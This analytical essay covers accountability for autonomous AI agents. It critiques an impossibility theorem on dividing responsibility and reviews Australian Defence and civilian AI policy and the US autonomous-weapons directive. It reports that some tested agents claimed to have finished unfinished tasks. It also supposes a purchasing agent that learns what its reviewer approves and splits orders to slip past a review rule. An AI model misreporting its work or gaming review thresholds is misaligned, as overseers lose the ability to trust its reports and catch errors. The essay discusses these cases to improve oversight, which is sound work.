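Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a highly autonomous system could remain under human control. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, April 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion. According to its theorem, once AI agents in certain arrangements exceed a computable level of autonomy, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can meet four basic conditions.

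In their model, people and AI agents all observe, act and influence one another. The theorem applies when influence runs in a mixed loop, a closed circuit that includes at least one person and one AI agent. A reviewer and an AI agent form such a loop if the agent adapts to the reviewer's decisions. The model also assumes that the feedback dies down and the parties settle into a stable pattern.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure four kinds of autonomy, but the theorem uses only two of them. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how little the supervisor's beliefs reveal about the agent's, from 0 if they reveal everything to 1 if they reveal nothing. Multiplying the two gives compound autonomy, which is roughly the fraction of the agent's behaviour that departs from human instructions for reasons nobody else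 can see.

They then divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which may go to people or to software, and impose these conditions:

1. Attributability: a party can hold a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
2. Foreseeability: a party's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given what that party did and knew when it acted.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one party's share must reach a fixed minimum.
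4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

Let *a* be the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in mixed loops, and *n* the number of parties in the smallest such loop. The theorem is that if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, no division of responsibility can meet all four conditions for every type of outcome. This threshold, called the Accountability Horizon, is 0.5 for a loop of two parties, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

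The proof concerns an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop can affect, so attributability rules out a share for anyone else. To foresee the outcome, each member has to predict what the others will do, but part of each AI agent's behaviour is hidden from the rest. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. Foreseeability therefore limits each share to 1 − *a*, and all *n* shares together to *n*(1 − *a*). Above the threshold, that maximum is less than 1, but completeness requires the shares to add up to exactly 1. Attributability, foreseeability and completeness therefore conflict whether or not non-vacuity is also required.

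Suppose the truck workshop has a loop of three parties. A forecasting agent predicts which parts the workshop will need, the logistics agent orders them, and the officer changes her maintenance plan based on what arrives. The forecasting agent then reads the new plan. Its executive autonomy is 0.9 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.8, which gives a compound autonomy of 0.72. The logistics agent's compound autonomy is 0.76, so *a*, the lower of the two, is 0.72, which is above the threshold of 0.67. No party can hold a share above 0.28, so the three shares total at most 0.84. At least 16% of the responsibility for the idle trucks therefore belongs to nobody.

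If the officer makes the forecasting agent follow her plan more closely, and its executive autonomy drops to 0.75, *a* falls to 0.6. Each party can now hold up to 0.4, so the shares can add up to 1. But with the officer limited to 0.4, at least 0.6 is left with two pieces of software that cannot answer to anyone. If only people could hold shares, she would have to take the full share, which is possible in the model only if *a* is zero.

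The paper's own examples also use invented figures. A hospital system is far below the threshold, at 0.175, and a trading firm is just below it, at 0.621. Raising the trading agents' autonomy until *a* reaches 0.7 leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. An office of elected officials whose AI systems receive no feedback has no loop, so no limit applies. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random systems, all of which behaved as the theorem predicts. But their program calculated the unassigned share from the theorem's formula, so the test could only confirm that the program was consistent with the theory, as they acknowledge.

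### Which condition to give up

The proof has a faulty step. With *a* at 0.72, it implies that the officer can give a probability of no more than 28% to the trucks standing idle. If nobody outside the loop can affect whether the trucks stand idle, nobody outside can affect whether they keep running either, so the same limit applies to both outcomes. Her probabilities could then total at most 56%, but they must add up to 100% because one of the two outcomes must happen. Hidden behaviour by the software may prevent her from making a better estimate than the usual frequency of idle trucks, but it does not push her estimate towards zero. The appendix includes that frequency at one stage of the derivation, but the main result leaves it out. If the trucks are idle in about half of all weeks, all three parties can foresee idle trucks with a probability of about 50%. Equal shares of one third would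 then meet the foreseeability condition, however autonomous the agents were.

For rare harms, the conditions do conflict, even when no AI is involved. A driver who runs a red light may have a 1% chance of hitting someone. If she hits someone, the foreseeability condition allows her at most 1% of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga partly base this condition on the idea in tort law that liability should match the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability concerns a harm that has already happened, and in the driver's case it is close to 100%. A more sensible condition would be that she should have foreseen a serious risk of hitting someone.

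Completeness is also doubtful. Baum and colleagues deny that holding one person more responsible leaves less responsibility for the others. The officer who failed to read the test report and the engineer who hid a known fault may each be fully answerable for the idle trucks. In a faultless accident, there may be nobody to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that unassigned responsibility is a failure of governance, and point to joint and several liability, under which a court can make each of several defendants liable for the whole loss. But that doctrine fits Baum and colleagues' view better, since it does not limit each defendant's liability to a fraction of the loss.

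Another option is to drop attributability. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as some Ubuntu and Confucian ethics would allow. Something similar happens in ordinary hierarchies when a minister has to explain a decision they neither made nor foresaw. This is a normal way to get an explanation, though it would be a poor basis for blame.

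So the result is mostly about the chosen definitions. Forums such as courts and parliaments do not need to divide the duty to explain into shares that add up to one, and a policy that names an officer does not require such a division. The same is true of the claim that audits and transparency cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. Transparency helps in the model, but Tibebu and Shemtaga count the improvement as a reduction in autonomy.

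The emphasis on loops is more useful. An agent that adapts to its reviewer may learn what she tends to approve, and her approvals are then weaker evidence that its orders are sound. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest preventing agents from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions, which an organisation can do without accepting their theorem.

### Limits set in advance

In the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues propose, the research leader gives her agent advance instructions, called a "normative agenda", and revises them as she inspects its work. The agenda states the purposes of the work, the values to weigh, the limits of the agent's authority, and the conditions under which it should stop and ask her. The logistics agent's agenda might forbid it to hold more stock than the workshop uses in a month and require it to stop and ask when a part number isn't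 in the truck's manual.

A person may lack the time to approve each act, and approving each one can also miss harms that are invisible in any single act. For example, a research leader's AI agent might turn down several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, and most of them might be with students who needed supervision. She could approve every refusal and still neglect her students. She would see the problem only by looking at the whole week with her duties as a supervisor in mind.

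This affects what control a person must have had to be answerable for a harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable for an action only if they had a chance, when they acted, to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that an earlier chance to take precautions is enough, because people take precautions for the same reasons. If he is right, there must be some limit on the harms a person has to answer for, since almost anyone could have taken some precaution against almost any harm. Baum and colleagues set this limit by the person's role.

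If the software did not follow a sound agenda, Baum and colleagues also hold its provider answerable, perhaps alongside the research leader. They leave out cases with several principals or with agents that negotiate with one another, so their account does not cover the purchase of the wrong valves.

An officer may also write an agenda, file the inspection reports and change nothing. Baum and colleagues admit that their account cannot prevent this, though they think it makes the pretence easier to detect. They note that some deployed agents, when tested, reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They argue that if people cannot inspect a high-risk agent's conduct or make it follow a revised agenda, its organisation should not deploy it yet.

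### Decisions before deployment

By the time the officer writes her agenda, other people have already made many of the important choices. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that governance must begin before deployment. Organisations set a system's objectives before engineers write any code, then decide which risks are acceptable and which tasks belong to people or to machines.

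The logistics agent's designer decides whether it compares part numbers or descriptions, and its tester decides whether to try numbers that differ by one letter. A procurement official can insist on access to the logs and test reports, and has far more bargaining power before signing the contract than the officer has afterwards. These people can also change the agent's surroundings, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest for self-driving cars that cannot safely share a lane with cyclists. For example, Defence could restrict the agent to a catalogue in which no two parts have similar numbers.

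If control makes it fair to hold someone accountable, each of these people should answer for the choices they controlled. This gives them a reason to take care while changes are still easy to make. It would also prevent a contractor from passing responsibility for every defect to the officer by handing over the software.

Holding designers accountable too has drawbacks. They know less than the officer about how a unit will use the agent, and they may have changed jobs before anything goes wrong. Holding everyone who shaped the system to account could also bring back the problem of many hands. One solution is to keep a single officer as the first person to question, and have each earlier decision-maker leave a signed record of what they decided and why. The officer could then explain her own choices and direct the inquiry to whoever made the earlier ones.

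### Forty-eight seconds per request

An agent's speed can make a duty to review its work unfair, even when the reviewer understands the work. Suppose agents send one reviewer 600 requests during an eight-hour shift, which gives her 48 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. She can check the price and quantity in that time, but probably not compare the part number with the truck's manual. If Defence blames her for every mistake, she becomes a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

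Now suppose the system refers only 5% of the requests to her. She has 30 to review and 16 minutes for each, which is long enough to open the manual or call the supplier. The other 570 go through without her seeing them.

Whether the 30 include the serious errors then depends on the rule that selects them. If 12 of the 600 requests contain a serious error, a random selection will include fewer than one of them on average. A rule that refers expensive orders might catch the 200 valves but would miss the free reservation. A rule that refers orders when the agent's confidence is low would miss the wrong valve if its confidence was high. And if the agent learns that orders above 100 units cause delays, it may start splitting an order for 200 into two orders for 100.

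Selective review finds more errors than reviewing everything only if the rule refers enough of the errors to her. For example, if she notices a third of the errors when she has 48 seconds per request and 90% when she has 16 minutes, reviewing all 600 requests would find four of the 12 errors. To do better by reviewing only 30, she needs the rule to refer at least five of the 12, since she would notice about 4.5 of those. Experiments are needed to measure the actual rates, but the same calculation would apply.

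The unit can test the rule by also giving her a random sample of the requests it let through. Ten extra requests a shift would cut her time per request to 12 minutes. If the rule misses three errors per shift, the sample will contain one about every 19 shifts. That is slow, but without a sample she might never learn which errors the rule misses.

It is fair to hold the reviewer accountable for how she handled the 30 requests. Whoever chose the rule should answer for letting the other 570 through unseen. This may be the logistics officer, if she set the rule or can change it. If the contractor set it and keeps it secret, the contractor should have to explain it.

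## Australia's defence and government policies: a named official for AI systems

Australia's Department of Defence requires an identifiable official to answer for each AI capability and to decide how people control it. The requirement appears in *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which has a 2025 copyright date but was released in March 2026. It resembles the rule for the truck workshop, where whoever decides which orders a person reviews should answer for the orders nobody reviews. Civilian departments follow a separate policy that also assigns AI systems to named people but makes them answer for less.

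### Scope and obligations

The settings apply to the Department of Defence, the Australian Defence Force and the Australian Submarine Agency. They cover every kind of AI, including the most advanced general-purpose models, from research to decommissioning, in both combat systems and office software. Defence lists logistics and maintenance among the uses it is investigating, so the agent that buys brake valves would be covered. The settings also implement commitments Australia made in three international declarations on military AI.

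Defence sets itself three obligations. One is lawfulness, which means complying with Australian law and international law, including the law of war and human rights law. Staff have to consider the law when they choose and buy a system as well as when they use it.

Adherence to values-based principles requires AI to be explainable, reliable and secure. Its makers must design it to limit unintended bias and harm, and its users must consider its effects on people. Defence staff must also use "informed judgement and care", and every outcome must be attributable to an identifiable Defence official.

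The duty to design against harm covers only harm that people can reasonably anticipate, while the accountability principle has no such limit. Nobody could have predicted that the logistics agent would reserve every brake valve in the district over a weekend, but under the settings an official would still have to answer for it. This is close to the strict answerability that Kiener defends, in which a person can owe an explanation without being at fault.

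Under the third obligation, proportionate controls, the amount of checking depends on the likely consequences of a mistake. Controls include testing, training, reporting and reviews after an incident. An agent that buys parts needs less checking than a system that recommends targets, but Defence gives no scale for working out how much less.

The Australian Signals Directorate, a large agency that handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, is outside the settings and applies a framework it published in January 2023. In that framework, the agency promises human oversight of its AI and "clear accountabilities" at every stage of development, but creates no equivalent of Defence's named official (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023). It is more specific about external oversight. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who has the powers of a standing royal commission, checks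 that the agency acts legally and properly. The agency also gives a parliamentary committee a yearly submission on its AI-based intelligence capabilities.

### The Accountable Officer

Defence calls the official who answers for an AI capability its Accountable Officer. The role goes to whoever is accountable for the capability at the current stage of its life cycle, such as a capability manager, capability sponsor or design authority. Roughly, a capability manager is the senior leader who must have a capability ready for use, a sponsor makes the case for acquiring it, and a design authority controls its technical design.

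The role is therefore attached to a job that someone already holds. The settings do not specify a minimum rank or who designates the officer, and they require no particular knowledge of AI. Accountability cannot pass to a technology, and a contractor's engineer is ineligible unless she is also a Defence official, however well she understands the software.

The Accountable Officer has to document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls. The officer must also monitor and report on how people detect and correct unintended bias and harm, and make sure users have enough training and support for the risk involved.

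The officer's most important decision is the choice of control model, Defence's term for how people interact with an AI system and control it, and how the system deals with other machines. Defence's examples include a human in the loop, a human on the loop, people and machines working as a team, and machines teaming with machines. Defence does not require a human in the loop for every system. If the order for 200 valves went out without anyone approving it, the Accountable Officer has to explain why that was an appropriate way to run a purchasing agent.

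Under the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 and Defence's own rules, Accountable Officers can delegate authority (the power to decide something) and responsibility (the job of getting it done) down the chain of command, but they remain accountable. Suppose a capability manager lets the logistics officer set the agent's spending limit and she sets it far too high. She has to explain the limit, and the manager has to explain why he gave her that power, what guidance came with it and how he checked her work.

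The settings give no reasons for this rule, but there are good ones. If accountability moved with the work, a brigadier could avoid answering for an awkward system by handing it to a captain, who could hand it to a sergeant. The sergeant, who has the least power to change the system, would then be accountable for it. Someone who delegates a power can also usually take it back, so the brigadier still has some control over what the sergeant does.

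A transfer moves the role itself to another official when the capability enters a new stage. The outgoing officer must first tell the next one about the system's risks, limitations and controls, including what the control model can and cannot do. Defence must record both transfers and delegations. Former Accountable Officers remain accountable for the decisions they made in the role.

### The logistics agent changes hands

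Suppose a colonel at army headquarters proposes the parts-buying agent. As capability sponsor, she is its first Accountable Officer. She decides that the agent should be able to place orders by itself and specifies which logs and test results the contractor must hand over.

During acquisition the role passes to the design authority, an engineer in the department. He accepts the contractor's test report, which shows that the agent sometimes confuses part numbers that differ by one letter. He records this as a known limitation and advises that the agent stop and ask whenever a part number is missing from the truck's manual.

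When the agent enters service, the role moves to the capability manager, a general. He reads the handover record and chooses a control model with a human on the loop. He delegates the agent's daily settings to the logistics officer in the truck workshop. She works with the agent every day but was never its Accountable Officer. Years later, when Defence retires the agent, an official has to answer for cancelling its access to the payment system and keeping its logs.

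After the wrong valves arrive, an inquiry would call the general first. If he ignored the engineer's warning in the handover record, he would have to explain why. If the engineer left the warning out, the general would still have to appear, but he could show that nobody told him and direct the inquiry to the engineer. The colonel would answer for whether the contract gave Defence the records it now needs, and the logistics officer for what she did about the two similar mix-ups last month.

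This arrangement is sound on paper because it keeps a single first point of contact and holds people accountable for their earlier choices even after they change jobs. But the settings do not cover what happens if an incoming officer thinks the system is unsafe and refuses to accept it. A general can probably insist on more tests, while a lower-ranked official may have to sign.

A second weakness is that the formal handovers follow the stages of a system's life, while software can change within a stage. For example, the contractor might replace the language model behind the agent. The agent would still be in service, so the Accountable Officer would stay the same and nobody would have to write a new handover record. Continuing assurance, one of the controls Defence requires, should pick up the change, but only if the contractor tells someone.

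That depends on the contract. Goussac and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recommend that states adapt their procurement to their commitments on military AI and publish clear expectations for suppliers. For the valve agent, an obvious expectation would be that the supplier tells Defence about every model change early enough for Defence to repeat the part-number test.

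### Legal reviews of weapons

Weapons that use AI must also pass a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For example, a weapon that nobody can aim at a military target would fail because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks.

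Defence staff must seek legal advice on an AI system in a weapon at the earliest opportunity, and the advice determines whether a full review is necessary and at which stages. The valve agent would probably never need one. A system that recommends targets is harder to classify because it fires nothing but may influence attacks so heavily that it counts as a means or method of warfare.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, discusses what should happen to such a system after its model is updated, retrained or replaced, and recommends that Defence publish a trigger for a new review. The article reads the settings too narrowly, as promising a review only at acquisition, when they provide for reviews throughout a system's life. Its main point still holds, because the settings do not identify any event that makes another review compulsory. The Lieber Institute's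 *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* likewise advises states that they may have to adapt their usual approach to reviews to the characteristics of AI.

The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) praises the requirement for legal reviews as a meaningful commitment that few states have made. Including the requirement in an AI policy is useful, but the treaty already bound Australia to carry out these reviews.

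Passing a review also does not settle who is accountable for a weapon's use. Lawyers may find that a weapon is lawful to use against ships at sea. If a commander then uses it in a crowded harbour, someone still has to explain that choice. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) calls reviews essential but insufficient. It argues that they can build confidence between states if each state shares how, when and against which standards it conducts them. States could do this without publishing the results. Defence's settings cover the timing only in general terms and do not set out the standards.

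### The officer and the user

Accountable Officers answer for an AI system's "use, decisions and outcomes", while every other official answers for their own contribution. "Use" is the difficult word, because the person using a system is seldom its Accountable Officer. For example, a general may be accountable for a system that orders parts without ever having used it to order a brake valve.

On the most natural reading, the general is accountable for putting the agent in the workshop with those controls and that training, and the logistics officer is accountable for how she ran it. Each can be fully accountable for their own part. But Defence has not set out this division, and each could try to blame the other in a borderline case. For example, if the training course never mentioned part numbers and the logistics officer didn't check them, the general could call her careless and she could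 blame the training.

The article on The Cove describes a much harder case, in which a coalition partner's AI model recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander did not build the model and cannot fully audit it. The commander also does not know whether to apply the partner's standard or Australia's, and has to improvise a procedure.

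Under the settings, this commander answers for the decision to strike. Some Accountable Officer should also answer for leaving the commander with 90 seconds and a model that Australians cannot examine. The article criticises published Australian doctrine for containing no standard for judging the commander's actions. An inquiry could hear the commander's explanation but would have little to compare it with.

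The article suggests procedures that units could try in the meantime. Before the commander authorises a strike, an operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the source of its data. For riskier strikes, a second person would also have to approve. A legal officer would work through five set questions, including whether evidence from outside the AI shows that the target is lawful. These steps would leave a better record for an inquiry, but they would take up some of the 90 seconds, and the question about independent evidence is useful only if there is time to look for any.

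Others think that Defence asks too much. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), by an author whose company works on the technology, is about electronic warfare systems that learn to jam signals they have never encountered and can change their behaviour by the hour. The author argues that nobody can trace inputs to outputs through a model with billions of parameters, as the explainability principle seems to demand. In the author's view, officials who are personally accountable for every outcome will sensibly avoid fielding systems they can't predict. The author would instead hold them accountable for the quality of testing and supervision, much as soldiers are held accountable for whether they acted reasonably.

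The author has a commercial interest, but the worry about deterring officials is fair. The author mostly treats answering for an outcome as taking the blame for it. An official who can show that she tested a jammer properly and supervised it well has accounted well for her decision, even if the jammer later cuts off a hospital's radios. But the settings do not protect her after she has given that account, and an official deciding whether to sign for a jammer might well want such protection in writing.

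The author also reads the phrase "reasonably anticipated impacts" as a foreseeability standard. In the settings, that phrase is part of the officer's duty to monitor bias and harm, and does not limit what the officer is accountable for. The complaint about traceability depends on how strictly one reads the principle. No large model can comply if the principle requires an explanation of every calculation inside a neural network, but many could if it requires a record of what signals the jammer received and what it did in response. Defence could clarify which reading it intends with a sentence of guidance.

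### Other organisations' agents

The settings contain no rule about agents that belong to someone else. The closest requirement is that the control model describe how an AI system interacts with other AI systems and machines. The general should therefore have decided what the logistics agent could accept from a supplier's sales agent, and he has to answer for its acceptance of the wrong valves. Defence requires a clear chain of custody and responsibility for AI "within Defence", and the supplier's staff are not Defence officials, so Defence does not have to find out who at the supplier would answer for the sales agent's misleading offer. A contract could require the supplier to name someone.

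Systems that Australia builds with its allies raise a similar problem. Under AUKUS, their defence partnership, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are developing AI-enabled payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles. They expect the first deliveries from 2027, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*. If one of these payloads goes wrong while Australia is using it, an Australian official will have to answer for it, perhaps relying on explanations that only British or American engineers can give.

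In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal*, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic list allocating responsibility across national and organisational boundaries among the challenges of joint development. The Australian parliament can question a named Australian official, but being named does not entitle that official to a partner's test data.

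### Questions, penalties and publicity

Bovens's definition of accountability also requires a forum and possible consequences. Defence has defined the accountable person carefully but the forum only loosely. The settings list several external bodies that oversee Defence, including parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General, and its intelligence agencies also answer to the Inspector-General. But these bodies mostly examine Defence or an agency as a whole. None is specifically responsible for questioning the Accountable Officer for a particular system, and the settings do not identify who receives the officer's reports on bias and harm.

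The settings also contain no penalties. An officer might still face consequences under military discipline, public service rules or the ordinary law, and a commander can always remove someone from a post. That possibility would meet Bovens's condition that the person may face consequences. It is less certain that an officer would face any for a careless handover record alone, although the whole arrangement relies on those records.

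The public may never learn who the officer is. Defence has to document delegations, transfers and risks, but the settings do not require it to publish these records or a list of its AI systems. The only contact on the Department of Defence's web page about the policy is an email address for the Defence AI Centre, which coordinates Defence's use of AI. The ambulance service could write there about its late valve, but it would not know whose decision it was complaining about, and the settings give it no right to a reply. Secrecy is easier to defend for a weapon than for a system that buys truck parts, where publishing the job title of the person in charge would reveal little.

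Published criticism has concentrated on how the rules will be put into practice. The Conversation's article calls the settings "thin on implementation" and closer to a statement of intent than a plan. Its complaints include the lack of detail about how the Army, Navy and Air Force will apply the rules, how Defence will test military AI, and how anyone will monitor compliance. The Defence AI Centre's tasks include developing ways to monitor compliance, so some of this work may be under way.

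In The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), Aina Turillazzi writes that funding for military AI is settled but the rules for it are unfinished. She wants a way to audit high-stakes decisions that people make with AI assistance, and she wants systems to be required to wait for human review at certain points in a crisis. An audit would give Accountable Officers the specific forum they lack. Turillazzi also cites Article 36 as requiring informed human judgement in targeting. The article is actually about reviewing weapons, but her case for audits does not depend on this claim.

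Defence returned to the subject in August 2026. *From hardware to algorithms*, by Veñegas, summarises an interview with Paul Robards, Defence's chief data integration officer, and Andrew Seedhouse, who heads a division that covers intelligence and cyber security. They said that officers stay personally accountable for all decisions, and that commanders have the final say over options that AI ranks for them. They also said that Defence tests experimental systems on ranges with physical limits, and keeps office systems in isolated environments until they pass security checks.

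The interview presents AI as an analytical tool rather than an autonomous agent. That is reassuring about targeting, but it does not cover software that places its own orders, and the settings allow machines to team with machines. The Accountable Officer is more necessary when AI acts on its own, because it is then harder to promise that commanders decide everything than when AI only advises.

### The civilian policy

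Most of the rest of the federal government follows the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). Version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025. All departments and other bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth must apply it, except Defence and the intelligence agencies, which can adopt parts of it voluntarily.

Each agency must appoint at least one accountable official, who is responsible for implementing the policy. The previous version of the policy had no other accountable role, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* did not make these officials responsible for the agency's individual uses of AI. An agency could therefore comply without naming anyone responsible for a particular system. Version 2.0 adds an accountable use case owner for each in-scope use of AI.

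The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* gives a system's owner duties that are mostly about process. The owner has to register the system, assess its likely impact, monitor it, and check the assessment again when something important changes. A Defence Accountable Officer has the far broader duty of answering for a system's "actions, outcomes and decisions". If a civilian agency ran the valve agent, an owner who could show a thorough assessment and regular monitoring would have done what the role requires, even if thirty trucks stood idle. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Human-centred values* guidance points to the agency or the relevant decision-maker as accountable for the decision itself. When software has made the decision, it may be difficult to say who that decision-maker was.

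The standard also recommends that agencies consider splitting the owner's role, for instance between a business area and a technology area. One owner then knows what the system is for and another knows how it works, but a citizen's question can be passed back and forth between them, which naming a single person is supposed to prevent.

The policy does not cover every use of AI. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* and the definitions that accompany it, a use is in scope if any of the following is true:

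- Its misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm to people, organisations or the environment.
- It will materially influence administrative decisions that affect them.
- Members of the public might deal with the AI directly, or feel significant effects from it, without human review.
- The AI uses personal, sensitive or classified information.
- The Digital Transformation Agency has directed that the use carries elevated risk.

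Grammar checkers and similar incidental tools are excluded, as is early experimentation that could not hurt anyone. The valve agent would probably be in scope because a shortage could harm other buyers, but only if the person assessing it considered them. Someone who considered only the agency's own trucks might well rate the possible harm as insignificant.

The policy defines an AI incident broadly, including events in which AI leads "directly or indirectly" to injury, so the death of the patient whose ambulance was waiting for a reserved valve could qualify. Defence requires reviews after incidents but does not define an incident, and an officer might not recognise that a parts reservation had led to a death in a civilian ambulance.

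The policy permits decisions without human review. A system is in scope if it might make such decisions and they could significantly affect the public. The policy also advises agencies to consider automated discretionary decisions carefully, but neither factor automatically makes a system high-risk. If the impact assessment finds a high inherent risk, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* rules require a board or senior executive to govern the system. The agency responsible for the system must also review it at least once a year and report it to the Digital Transformation Agency, but doesn't need approval to go ahead. This approach is fairly permissive given Australia's experience with Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

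Some departments have promised more. APS AI Tracker, a website that follows changes in agencies' public statements, has a page for each of two such departments. *Department of Home Affairs* records a commitment that no AI system will make administrative decisions or take actions affecting individuals without human review. *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* records a promise that AI will not make decisions affecting people or organisations without human "oversight". Oversight is a looser term than review, since someone can oversee a system without looking at each decision.

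The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* requirements gave agencies six months from the start of the policy to settle a strategic position on AI. Within twelve months, by 15 December 2026, agencies must name their use case owners, create an internal register of in-scope systems and start assessing new systems. The deadline for existing systems that they have not yet assessed is 30 April 2027. An older system could therefore affect the public for more than a year under the new policy before an agency has to name its owner.

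The register records each owner's name and email address, and agencies must send it to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. In civilian government, an outside body therefore regularly receives a list of who is accountable for what, which Defence's settings do not provide for. But the policy does not require agencies to publish the register. The public instead gets a transparency statement, reviewed at least once a year, about each agency's general approach to AI.

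The position an agency publishes as accountable for AI can change within months. APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal* shows that the tribunal, which reviews government decisions, changed its accountable official from its chief information officer to its chief operating officer in December 2025, and back in February 2026. Someone with a question about the tribunal's use of AI in January 2026 would need to find out who was accountable then, because the current statement lists a different position.

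## Military rules on human responsibility in the United States, the United Kingdom and international law

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to be designed to allow enough human judgement, whereas Australia's Defence settings attach accountability to a job. The directive covers only weapons, so it would not apply to software that buys truck parts. It also excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities.

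In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treated the update as still to come. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Congress may know more than the public, because the Pentagon has to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence bill.

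### What counts as human judgement

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

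US policy does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any radar truck it finds in a 20-kilometre stretch of desert during the next hour. She never sees the individual trucks, but she exercises judgement when she chooses the area, the hour and the kind of target, and when she checks whether anything else there might resemble a radar truck. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit such weapons, although some news reports have claimed that it does.

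Other requirements support the commander's judgement. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more instructions. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch functions off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the weapon's technology and data.

But the directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 version replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds less like a legal duty, although a Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was unintentional. The requirement is otherwise the same as in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, describes the phrase as central to the American position in United Nations talks.

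There is a case for leaving the word open. The crew of a gun that shoots down missiles has seconds to act, while a drone hunting vehicles near a town could wait for someone to look at a picture. A single fixed level of judgement would suit one of them badly. But an open standard depends on the people who apply it, and on whether anyone can make them explain their decisions. The directive also leaves open how much error is acceptable. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and gives no figure.

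### Who reviews a weapon

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

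These officials verify that the design allows human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before the weapon enters service, they also check that demonstrations have shown that the controls and training work. This partly answers Human Rights Watch, because these officials decide what is appropriate for a particular weapon. But the directive does not require them to publish their reasons, or to explain themselves if the weapon later kills the wrong people.

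A weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that it falls outside its earlier approval. Australia's settings contain no such requirement. People can disagree about what counts as substantial, and a supplier that has retrained a model may well call the change minor.

Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review, as are some non-lethal weapons. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more for accountability. Their software can find targets, rank them and time the shot without senior approval, provided that an operator keeps control over the choice of target. The directive sets no minimum time for that choice, so an operator who approves a target every ten seconds might keep a system out of review, even if her approval adds no more than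 the logistics officer's approval of parts she knows nothing about. Acquisition staff have to document why the exemption applies, but they do not have to convince the three officials.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people read the definition of an autonomous weapon as covering drones and munitions, and overlook the software that commands them. CSIS would extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would subject more software to review, even though the CSIS researchers want the United States to adopt autonomous systems faster.

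The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon must now notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and expected duration. It must also report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Basumallik and colleagues recommend a further notice whenever a waiver runs past its expected end.

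These committees come closest to being an outside forum for decisions under the directive. The public learns much less, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about specific weapons in the review process. Internal oversight is also limited. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

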